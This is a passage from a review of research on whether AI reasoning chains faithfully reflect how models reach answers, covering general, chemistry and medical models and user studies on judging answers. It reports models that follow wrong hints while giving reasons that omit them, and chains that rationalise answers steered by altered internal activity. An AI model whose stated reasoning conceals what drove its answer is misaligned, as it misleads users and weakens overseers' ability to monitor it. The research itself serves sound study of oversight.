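| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The inserted errors were numerical in the school mathematics questions and verbal in the others, so the table alone cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type. But when Jia and Mu inserted numerical errors into harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% carried through, compared with only 6.5% of verbal errors in school mathematics. They found a similar trend in a Llama model and a weaker one in a small reasoning model, in which fewer errors carried through.

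If an error in the chain carries through to the answer, the text clearly constrained the answer. The chain may still have mattered if the error does not carry through, since the model could have detected it by comparing it with the question or with earlier steps. Gemma may also follow more errors on hard questions because it is worse at detecting them there. Jia and Mu therefore measure how much a model's answer depends on its text, which is only part of faithfulness.

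In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to the chains of nine open models, including false facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models usually recovered and reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". All nine had solved every problem before the changes, so the questions were well within their ability.

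Paraphrasing a chain without altering its meaning still lowered accuracy, apparently because the paraphrase had fewer expressions of doubt. A chemist would probably skip over the word "wait", but it may do more to help the model reach the right answer than the sentence about chemistry that follows it.

After someone edits an ordinary reasoning chain, it is often unclear how the answer should change. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the intermediate steps determine the result. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a true-or-false checklist and then adding up the marks, so flipping an entry changes the correct total by a known amount. In another, the model traces the values in a short computer program and states the output.

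Somov and colleagues tested twelve models, measuring how often the result matched the original working and how often it matched both the original and the edited version. The second rate was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on three of four tasks. This gap overstates the problem, because a model that makes occasional slips is less likely to be right twice than once. On the chemistry task, average agreement fell slightly, from 63% with the original checklists to 58% with the edited ones. On the programming task it fell from 46% to 30%, and for the largest model from 74% to 17%.

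The results probably differ between the tasks because a model needs the checklist to work out the marks, but it can calculate a program's output from the code and ignore the trace. The larger model is probably better at doing this without the trace. An expert who corrects one line of a chain therefore cannot assume that the answer will change to match.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity can show whether the answer was available before the chain reached it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at each point in a chain. The first used a probe, a small program trained to find patterns in the model's internal activity. The second interrupted the model and made it answer at once. In the third, another language model read the chain so far and reported which answer,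 if any, the chain had reached.

On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right at the start of the chain, long before the reader could tell the answer. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the reader improved, with zero meaning that they kept pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader lagged behind the probe even on the hard questions.

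The paper calls the extra text "performative", which may be too harsh. A chemist who guesses a structure at a glance and then checks it isn't performing, because the check could prove the guess wrong. Phrases that signal a change of direction appeared almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift, so at least some of the visible reconsidering was real. But stopping the chain once the probe's confidence was high cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Most of the text on the easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer.

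A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether it does by altering the model's internal activity. They studied whether a model would call an outside tool, such as a search engine, and could sometimes predict its choice from this activity before it wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The chain then often contained reasons for the new choice rather than objections to it. In those cases, a reader would see a sensible argument and no sign that the researchers had interfered.

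These methods come closest to observing the computation itself, but they require access to the model's internals, which users of closed models do not have. Barez and colleagues add that the most detailed methods need too much computation for very large models, while methods that need less, such as probes, give only a coarse picture.

### Can a reader spot the steps that matter?

If some steps affect the answer and others do not, a careful reader might hope to tell them apart. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems, with language models as the readers. They measured the importance of a step by restarting the model 50 times before the step and 50 times after it. If $V$ is the share of restarts that reach the original answer without the step and $Q$ is the share with it, the importance is

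$$A = Q - V.$$

One chain contains two similar-looking sentences in which the model asks whether it has made an error. The first time, the chance of reaching its final answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from 0.52 to 0.94, so $A = 0.42$.

In the main test set, only 1.8% of steps changed the chance by more than 0.1. The best general-purpose reader's score for finding these steps was one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Readers trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. Du and colleagues did not test people, who may do better or worse.

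A step can have a low value of $A$ and still be necessary. If a model works out the same sum every time it restarts, the step containing the sum scores zero, even though the model may need to write it. Du and colleagues acknowledge this, but they conclude from the high starting values that models had effectively solved many problems before they began to write. A model that always solved the problem by writing out the steps would also have high starting values.

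### Chains that the model cannot do without

The case for trusting a chain is strongest when the model cannot reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may have to do part of a long calculation in the text. Du and colleagues write that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, citing two 2025 studies, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Von Arx and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR.

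This would also explain why hint tests give poor results. In the online discussion *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a commenter on Chen and colleagues' paper points out that using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. A model could copy a professor's answer this way, but a plan with many dependent steps, such as a 15-step synthesis, would be much harder to hide.

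Chains mattered more on harder questions in the studies by Jia and Mu and by Boppana and colleagues, which supports this view. But even when a model needs a chain, the words may not mean what they seem to. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens improved a model's performance, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. Some of the benefit of a chain may come from the extra computation, not from what the text says.

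In the Redwood Research tests, almost all of the thirty models followed incorrect hints more often on the harder GPQA Diamond questions than on MMLU. A model may therefore rely heavily on its chain to solve a difficult problem and still not mention the hint that decided its answer.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek models of different sizes on the same MMLU questions. The largest model's answer was readable near the start of the chain, while the smallest model's became readable only in the second half. A larger model may therefore not need a chain that a smaller one needs, even if the two chains read the same.

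## Do the chains of scientific and medical models drive their answers?

The chains partly drive the answers. When Li and colleagues replaced Chem-R's whole chain with one about a different molecule, about 30% of its right answers became wrong. Far fewer became wrong when they changed only the names of functional groups, the part of the chain a chemist can most easily check. The medical results are harder to interpret because two of the main studies changed the question rather than the chain.

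### Changing a functional group in the chain or in the question

Li and colleagues replaced the name of a chemical group with a wrong one, either in Chem-R's chain or in the question, then had the model write its answer again and counted how many right answers became wrong. For example, if a caption describing aspirin mentioned its carboxylic acid, and Chem-R mentioned the acid in its chain and then wrote the right molecule, they would replace "carboxylic acid" with the name of another group, such as an amide.

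Across the models and tasks tested, putting wrong names in the chain made 1% to 11% of right answers wrong, while putting them in the question made 16% to 78% wrong. The 78% came from ChemDFM-R on the design and editing problems (475 of 612 answers). The tests covered Chem-R, its retrained version and ChemDFM-R, but not ether0.

A high figure for the question is appropriate. If the caption now specifies an amide, aspirin is no longer the right molecule, and a model that uses the caption should write a different one. The figure is useful for comparison because it shows that the same change of name can have a large effect.

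For Chem-R, Li and colleagues also compared several changes to the chain, using 4,950 right answers from three tasks (writing molecules from captions, describing molecules and finding ingredients):

| Change to the chain | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Synonyms for the functional groups | 2.3% |
| Wrong names for the functional groups | 7% |
| A real chain about another molecule | about 30% |

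The synonyms are a control that keeps the meaning the same, so they show how often an answer changes merely because someone has edited the text. Li and colleagues describe 7% as close to the control rate, but with almost 5,000 answers the difference is much too large to be chance. The effect is small, but roughly one right answer in twenty did depend on the names being correct.

As another control, Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on the same answers, in case the questions suited to one were easier than those suited to the other. They had results for both changes on 669 of Chem-R's correct answers. Wrong names in the chain made 34 of these answers wrong (5.1%), while wrong names in the question made 276 wrong (41.3%).

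They also measured smaller effects, which might not be enough to change an answer. For this they kept the right answer fixed and calculated how probable the model found it before and after the change. If the logarithm of the probability changes by an average of $\Delta$ for each of the answer's $n$ tokens, then

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}} = e^{n\Delta}.$$

For Chem-R, $\Delta$ was −0.0007 when one name in the chain was wrong and −0.20 when the name in the question was wrong. For a 30-token answer, the first change would reduce the answer's probability to 98% of its original value, and the second to about 0.25% of it.

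After someone edits the chain, the caption still says "carboxylic acid", so the model can get the correct group from there. Li and colleagues therefore separated the names that the chain repeated from the question from those that the model had worked out. Wrong names had very little effect in either case, so copying from the caption can't fully explain the result. However, a group that the model worked out may still be implied by the rest of the question or by a structure elsewhere in the chain.

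Replacing the whole chain removes these other clues from it. The 30% figure shows that the chain matters, but Chem-R still gave the right answer about 70% of the time after a chain about the wrong molecule. This fits the finding that Chem-R did almost as well on most tasks before it learned to write chains. The 30% figure also combines two effects, since the model loses its own chain and may be misled by the new one.

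Some chemistry models do their intermediate steps in hidden numerical states instead of text, and the content of those states seems to matter even less than that of written steps. In *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) replaced the states of one such model, LatentChem, with those it had computed for a different molecule. The model kept 94.5% to 103.3% of its score on tasks where it had to improve a molecule's properties.

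All the percentages for Chem-R and ChemDFM-R describe answers that were initially right. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats this restriction as a selection effect and scores every response, right or wrong, in its own protocol. The restriction matters here because questions that a model gets right are probably easier for it, and general models depend less on their chains when questions are easy. A test that starts from right answers and mostly true claims also cannot show whether an invented amide ever causes a wrong answer, which is what a chemist would most like to know.

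### Changing the structures drafted in the chain

Chem-R's chains often contain draft fragments of SMILES as well as prose. To test whether these drafts affect the answer, Li and colleagues took chains that contained a draft and ended in a correct answer. They replaced the draft with a valid but wrong structure and left the prose unchanged. For comparison, they also changed the names of functional groups in the same chains.

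| Change to the chain | Chem-R: answers spoiled | Retrained Chem-R: answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong functional-group names | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Wrong structure in place of the draft | 11.4% | 31.9% |
| Wrong structure, partial drafts only | 11.5% | 34.6% |

The last row shows that the effect was about the same in chains that contained only part of the molecule, so copying a finished answer cannot explain it. This check matters because some chains contain the complete answer, and if a model copies it from there, changing the chain amounts to changing the answer.

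Li and colleagues also replaced drafts with an empty placeholder, which spoiled fewer answers than a wrong structure did. The 11.4% therefore measures how often Chem-R follows a wrong draft, and it needs a correct one less often than that. A wrong structure also supplies more wrong information than a wrong name, because it specifies particular atoms and bonds rather than only a type of group. This may explain some of the difference between 11.4% and 5.7%.

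The retrained model is the clearer case. Its developers rewarded it for true statements in its chain, and its answers then depended much more on its drafts and even less on its functional-group names. It names groups more truthfully than the original, but the names a reader might check still rarely affect the answer.

ChemDFM-R was meant to be a negative control, a case where the effect should be absent, because it drafts a structure in only 8% of the chains that lead to right answers. When it did write a draft, replacing it with a wrong one made 7.3% of the answers wrong, not far below Chem-R's 11.4%. The two models differ mainly in how often they write drafts. If 8% of ChemDFM-R's right answers have a draft and 7.3% of those depend on it, wrong drafts would spoil only about 0.6% of its right answers overall.

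### Working space with unreliable prose

Li and colleagues conclude that the chain is a "hallucination-prone molecular scratchpad". A SMILES string is easy to get wrong because a model that opens a ring early in the string must close it later. If the model drafts a fragment in the chain, it can reuse that fragment in the final string, even if the sentence next to the fragment names a group that the molecule does not have.

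This would explain how a right answer can follow a false explanation, and why Chem-R's fabrications are almost unrelated to its accuracy. It also means that the chain is neither a faithful explanation nor purely an after-the-fact justification. This is a problem for chemists, because the prose about functional groups is the easiest text to read but has little influence on the answer.

The evidence for this account is good for Chem-R but has limits. Almost nine in ten of its right answers stayed right when the draft was wrong, so the drafts help, but only some answers depend on them. In the prose, Li and colleagues changed only the names of functional groups. They did not change statements about where a group is attached or how a reaction proceeds, which could matter more.

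Another of their measurements supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. They sampled eight answers to each question and calculated the entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more. Replacing the whole chain with one about the wrong molecule raised entropy by 0.05 to 0.32, while wrong functional-group names changed it by 0.03 to 0.04 in the models built on Llama. At the low end of the first range, replacing the chain had barely more effect than getting a few names wrong.

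### What saliency and attention suggest about each model

Li and colleagues also examined which parts of the chain the models were most sensitive to, without changing any text. They used saliency, which estimates how much the probability of the answer would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. To compare types of token, they divided each type's share of the total saliency by its share of the text, so a score of 1 is average. If SMILES fragments make up 10% of a chain but account for 25% of the saliency, their score is 2.5.

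| Model | Saliency of SMILES fragments | Answers spoiled by a wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained Chem-R | 3.2 | 31.9% |
| Chem-R | 2.5 | 11.4% |
| ether0 | 1.6 | not tested |
| ChemDFM-R | 1.2 | 7.3% |

Functional-group words scored below 1 in all four models. The models rank in the same order in both columns, which is encouraging, but there are only three pairs of figures, and two come from versions of the same model.

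Attention measures how much a model draws on one token when it processes another. When the same functional-group word appeared in both the question and the chain, Chem-R's answer tokens attended 20 times as much to the word in the question as to the one in the chain. For ChemDFM-R, the ratio was 4. Within the chain, ether0's answer tokens attended about twice as much to SMILES fragments as to functional-group words, while ChemDFM-R's attended more to the words.

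Li and colleagues infer that the models use their chains differently. Chem-R and ether0 draft pieces of the molecule, while ChemDFM-R seems to rely on descriptions of the molecule's core, the numbers that give the positions of its groups, and parts of its chemical name. This is plausible because a systematic name can specify a whole structure without a SMILES string.

But only the claim about Chem-R rests on a thorough test. A token can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer, and saliency measures the effect of tiny numerical changes, whereas a scientist wants to know what would happen if the chain contained a different word. Nobody in this study changed ether0's drafts to see what happened. The evidence for ChemDFM-R is weaker still because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, their token categories do not cleanly separate out the features they think the model uses. A direct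 test would be to change "2-" to "4-" in ChemDFM-R's chains and check whether the group moves in the answer.

ChemDFM-R's training focused on functional groups, yet wrong group names in the chain changed at most 11% of its correct answers to incorrect ones. The training may still have helped the model recognise groups in the question, which clearly affect the answer.

### Removing clinical facts from exam questions

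*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is the medical study closest to these experiments. The researchers gave three general models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered in up to five reasoning steps. The researchers report that removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and take this as a sign that the steps often do not drive the answer.

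Their example prompts show that they blanked out text in the question and did not remove steps from the chain. Each step had to include an exact quotation from the question, and that quotation was the text they blanked out. The model then wrote new reasoning from scratch. Jiang and colleagues' review describes the experiment as redacting reasoning steps, which is easy to misread in the same way. The experiment measures how often a single clinical fact that the model cited was necessary for its answer.

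In the published example, a six-month-old boy has recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles full of microbes in his white blood cells. The answer is Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder of the immune system. One blanked-out quotation is "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that the boy has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections. Even without that sentence, the hair and the blood cells would point to the same disease. A doctor who saw all of these facts could truthfully cite each one as a reason, but would give the same answer if any one of them were missing.

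A figure of 10% is therefore compatible with faithful reasoning from several clues that each support the answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one fact at a time gives only a lower bound on its influence. A stronger test would have to remove several facts together, or compare the effects of removing cited facts and uncited ones. If removing an uncited fact changed the answer just as often, readers could not learn from the citations which facts mattered.

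The paper also reports that removing steps "improved predictions more often than it harmed them", which would be strange if the steps were the real reasons for the answers. This conclusion comes from comparing two rates with very different denominators. The damage rate is the share of removals that made the answer wrong, among questions the model first got right. The rescue rate is the share that made the answer right, among questions the model first got wrong. There were only 8 of these initially wrong answers for ChatGPT, 14 for Claude and 11 for Gemini.

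If $a$ is the original accuracy, $d$ the damage rate and $r$ the rescue rate, the accuracy after a removal is

$$a(1-d) + (1-a)r.$$

For ChatGPT this gives $0.92 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.31 = 0.90$, which matches the reported result. The same rates can be converted into the average number of answers spoiled and corrected per 100 questions:

| Model | Damage rate | Rescue rate | Spoiled per 100 questions | Corrected per 100 questions |
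|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 5% | 31% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11% | 14% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 22% | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Removing facts harmed more answers than it helped, so accuracy fell for all three models. The paper's text lists Claude's drop as 0.01, but its results table lists 0.08, and the damage and rescue rates are consistent with 0.08.

Some of the rescues may also be luck. A model that has just given a wrong answer may be unsure, and can answer correctly when asked again, whether or not anything is missing from the question. Afolabi and colleagues do not report how often the models changed their answers when asked the same question twice.

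### The same problem in a larger study

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar method with 150 exam questions and six models, two of them specialised for medicine (MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B). Each model listed up to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question in turn, and the answer changed in 23.3% of cases. They call the concepts that didn't change the answer rationalisations, but this conclusion has the same weakness, since a concept can be a real reason for an answer even if deleting it doesn't change that answer.

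They also asked each unchanged question ten times, which gives a rough guide to how much the answers vary by chance. The middle column below shows the share of those repeats that differed from a model's usual answer.

| Model | Departures when nothing changed | Changes when a concept was missing |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
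| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the repeats used a setting that makes answers more varied and the paper does not give the setting for the deletions. Still, MedGemma's answers changed far more often when a concept was missing, so at least some of the concepts it cited affected its answers. Chance alone could account for nearly all the changes in OpenBioLLM's answers. Chance may also explain a published example that lists "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept whose removal changed the answer, since the case as printed never mentions that syndrome.

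Deleting a concept changed the answer in 21% of cases when the model had been right and 40% when it had been wrong. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models reach right answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. Chance variation offers a simpler explanation, because a model that is wrong is often unsure, and its answer will change more easily for any reason. Questions that models get right may also contain more clues than the model needs. Neither explanation requires the reasoning behind right answers to be less faithful.

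### Wrong hints in medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues obtained clearer results by adding a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to the same 100 questions. When the hint was wrong, the models usually followed it:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
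| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The hint changed most of the answers, and two of the models gave medical reasons without mentioning it. Claude's 51% is a share of all its answers to questions with a wrong hint, including those where it ignored the hint. It followed the hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was right, none of the models mentioned it in any of the 100 questions.

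Following a line that states the correct answer is not unreasonable, and the test shows little about how the models treat a doubtful remark in a patient's notes. It also examined only the two-to-four-sentence explanations the models had to write, not their raw chains. Software searched these explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint". A fuller chain might have mentioned the hint where the short explanation did not.

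Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added misleading sentences to medical questions and checked whether three general models mentioned them. Where raw chains were available, 81% to 98% of the chains mentioned the added sentences, compared with 7% to 90% of the visible responses. Between 73% and 93% of responses failed to mention a bare assertion of the wrong answer, while 10% to 54% failed to mention invented clinical evidence. The models also followed bare assertions more often than invented evidence. GPT-5.4 followed the assertions on 49% of questions and the invented evidence on 21%, although it largely ignored assertions that came from the patient.

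In the same study, Linzmayer and Elhadad tested whether chains that never mention a misleading sentence still carry its influence. They took 40 such chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and cut each one off at various points. They then attached the beginning to the original question, without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish 30 times. Any shift towards the wrong answer must then come from the text of the chain. When the misleading sentence contained invented evidence, the wrong answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through the chain. When it was a bare assertion, this happened nearly three quarters of the way through.

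So the chain drove the answer in these cases, although it did not show where the error came from. The result for invented evidence is more informative than the late rise, because a nearly finished chain has often already reached an answer, and continuing it would naturally produce that answer. The researchers did not run the same test on chains from questions with no misleading sentence, which would show how much of the late rise is ordinary. They also selected chains where the misleading sentence had a clear effect, so the experiment shows that a chain can drive the answer in this way but not how often it does.

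Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of Turpin and colleagues' test, placing the correct answer at position B in every example question. The models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases where it was wrong. None of the explanations mentioned the position, but this is not a flaw, because the position barely affected the answers.

### Editing the chains of medical specialists

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning chains of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. The models included the specialists BioMistral, Meditron, Med42, OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT-o1, the last of which was trained to reason about medicine. The researchers cut chains in half, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, then had the model continue from the edited chain. The median change in accuracy was about zero,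 and for 11 of the 14 models the change was no more than 1.6 percentage points. HuatuoGPT-o1 became slightly more accurate.

This evidence that medical chains do not matter is weaker than it looks, because most of the edits were mild. One inserted sentence was a reminder about the order of operations, and a changed number could be a patient's age altered by one year. None of the edits made the chain point to a different disease. The model also still had the whole question and could write the missing steps again when it continued. The change in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed, because some may go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Replacing the whole chain, as Li and colleagues did with Chem-R, would be a much harder test.

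Asking the nine ordinary open models to reason did not make them more accurate than asking for the answer alone. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. Damaging the chain probably makes little difference because the models can answer exam questions without writing one. The general models in earlier tests showed the same pattern on questions that mostly require recall. A case that unfolds over several days, with results to combine and treatments to adjust, might depend much more on the chain.

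Xu and colleagues also made small clinical changes to the questions, such as replacing "acute" with "chronic" or changing the patient's age. In 72.9% of cases, the new detail was missing from the new chain and the answer stayed the same. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about preventing chronic mountain sickness with a chain about the acute form, which suggests that it reproduced a familiar answer.

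That example is a real error, but the 72.9% also includes chains with nothing wrong with them. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the changed questions and agreed that the original answer was still defensible, or at least not clearly wrong, in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer was usually acceptable, then, and a chain need not mention a patient's age if it doesn't affect the choice. BioMistral had the highest rate, 95.9%, but its chains are so short that they have little room for any details.

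The rates for the specialists varied as much as those for the general models, so medical training did not make a consistent difference. Meditron had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but only because its answers often changed without any mention of the new detail. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" in their title to mean that a chain does not cause the answer, and they note that such a chain could still help a reader check the answer.

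### Models and fields that remain untested

In these studies, researchers have edited the chains of only two released chemistry specialists, Chem-R and ChemDFM-R, to see whether the answer changes. For ether0, the only evidence comes from saliency and attention. *MolReasoner* (2025), which introduces another chemistry model with visible reasoning, reports a strong link between the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer, but as with the diagnoses in the Johannesburg study, this does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. RetroDFM-R would be particularly useful to test because it plans syntheses, a task with many dependent steps.

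Xu and colleagues' mild edits are the most direct test of specialist medical models. Researchers have deleted facts from the questions given to MedGemma, but have not edited its chains. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that checked whether a model's internal activity matched its written reasoning.

In biology, Fang and colleagues changed the inputs of several models but not their chains. Besides BioReason-Pro, which mostly follows another model's predictions, they studied C2S-Scale, a model that identifies a cell's type from its active genes. Removing the genes that best distinguish a cell type changed the model's answers, so it does use them. But when they asked it to explain its answers, 63% to 85% of the genes it named were for ribosomal proteins, which nearly all cells need to make proteins. Almost all the genes it named were in the data, but its explanations cited the wrong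 evidence.

The survey by Ferdinan and colleagues describes other biological models trained on reasoning written by larger general models. One of them learned from o4-mini chains that another model had filtered. None of the experiments here tested those models or the astronomy model AstroSage-70B. The results for Chem-R are a poor guide to them, since even two chemistry models with similar tasks seem to use their chains differently.

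Another gap is that nearly all these tests use multiple-choice questions or ask for a specific molecule, because software can then tell whether the answer has changed. The ChemDFM-R paper uses open questions, such as why a reaction favours one product, to support its claims about the model working with scientists. The answer to such a question is itself an explanation, so an experimenter who edits the chain has to decide which differences in the new answer count as a change.

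## Does seeing the chain help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

In some experiments, reading a model's reasoning helped people judge its answers, especially when they could compare the reasoning with something else. In others, it made people more confident or more inclined to agree with the model, but no better at judging its answers. Several studies were too small to show an effect either way. The participants were students and members of the public, so the results may not apply to doctors and researchers.

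### Measuring whether people can tell the difference

Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and a single number can measure it. Suppose people accept a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The acceptance gap is

$$G = a - b.$$

Someone who accepts every answer, or accepts answers at random, has a gap of zero. Someone who judges perfectly has a gap of 100 percentage points. If half of the model's answers are right, the share of correct judgments is

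$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}G,$$

so a gap of 20 points means that people judge 60% of the answers correctly, when tossing a coin would give 50%. A chain that only persuades raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged, while an informative one widens it.

### Hard exam questions

Palod and colleagues gave each of 125 people eight hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow the science but would seldom be able to solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong.

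Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's raw chain, a summary of the chain, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw chain | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
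| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table does not plainly support this. People who saw the raw chain accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points, almost the same as with the two-sided explanation.

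The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers call "false trust", was lower with the raw chain (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), although they write that chains increased it. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers than they did without any explanation, and the increase was 3.8 points.

It would be just as hasty to conclude that the chain helped, because the sample is small. With 25 people judging four right and four wrong answers, each percentage in the table comes from about 100 judgments. If $n$ is the number of judgments behind each percentage, the standard error of a gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

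$$\mathrm{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n}}.$$

For the answer alone, this gives 7.0 points, and for the raw chain 6.6. The standard error of the difference between the two gaps is therefore

$$\sqrt{7.0^2 + 6.6^2} \approx 9.6 \text{ points}.$$

The observed difference is 14.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 34, so the chain could have made people slightly worse at judging answers or much better. This calculation treats all the judgments as independent, but each person made eight, and the true uncertainty is larger if some people are much better judges than others. Under the same assumptions, a study would need more than 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

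The participants' ratings suggest how a chain might inform some readers and mislead others. After each question, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the raw chain helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged it correctly 66.7% of the time. The published percentages imply that about 45% of the answers were wrong after helpful chains and about 56% after unhelpful ones. Finding a chain unhelpful was therefore a weak sign that the answer was wrong, and participants who found a chain helpful accepted the answer much more often than they should have.

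People also misjudged which text came closest to showing the AI's reasoning. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the raw chain, even though a different model had written the explanation afterwards to defend the AI's answer.

### Text that people can check

Explanations had a clearer benefit in one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. They saw an AI's answer to each question before choosing their own, and the AI was right on six of the ten. One group saw explanations from ChatGPT-5, which were arguments for the AI's answer rather than raw reasoning chains.

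| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The explanation raised both of the first two rates, which persuasion alone could not do. Cohen and colleagues counted a wrong answer as corrected only if the person also found the right one, so the table does not give exact acceptance gaps. But people with ChatGPT-5's explanation accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, so their gap was at least 36.7 points. They were also the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, though they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

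The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

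In a larger experiment with the visual puzzles, each group of 20 people got a different kind of support. People who saw a language model's explanation accepted 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. This difference was not quite statistically significant, and overall accuracy was similar with every kind of support.

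The difference between the two tasks probably comes from how easily a reader can check the explanation. A logic question is already in words, so a reader can compare each step with the passage and may notice one that does not follow. With a visual puzzle, the reader first has to match the words to the shapes. A chemist faces a similar difficulty when a chain mentions an amide and there is only a SMILES string to compare it with. A drawing of the molecule would make the comparison easier.

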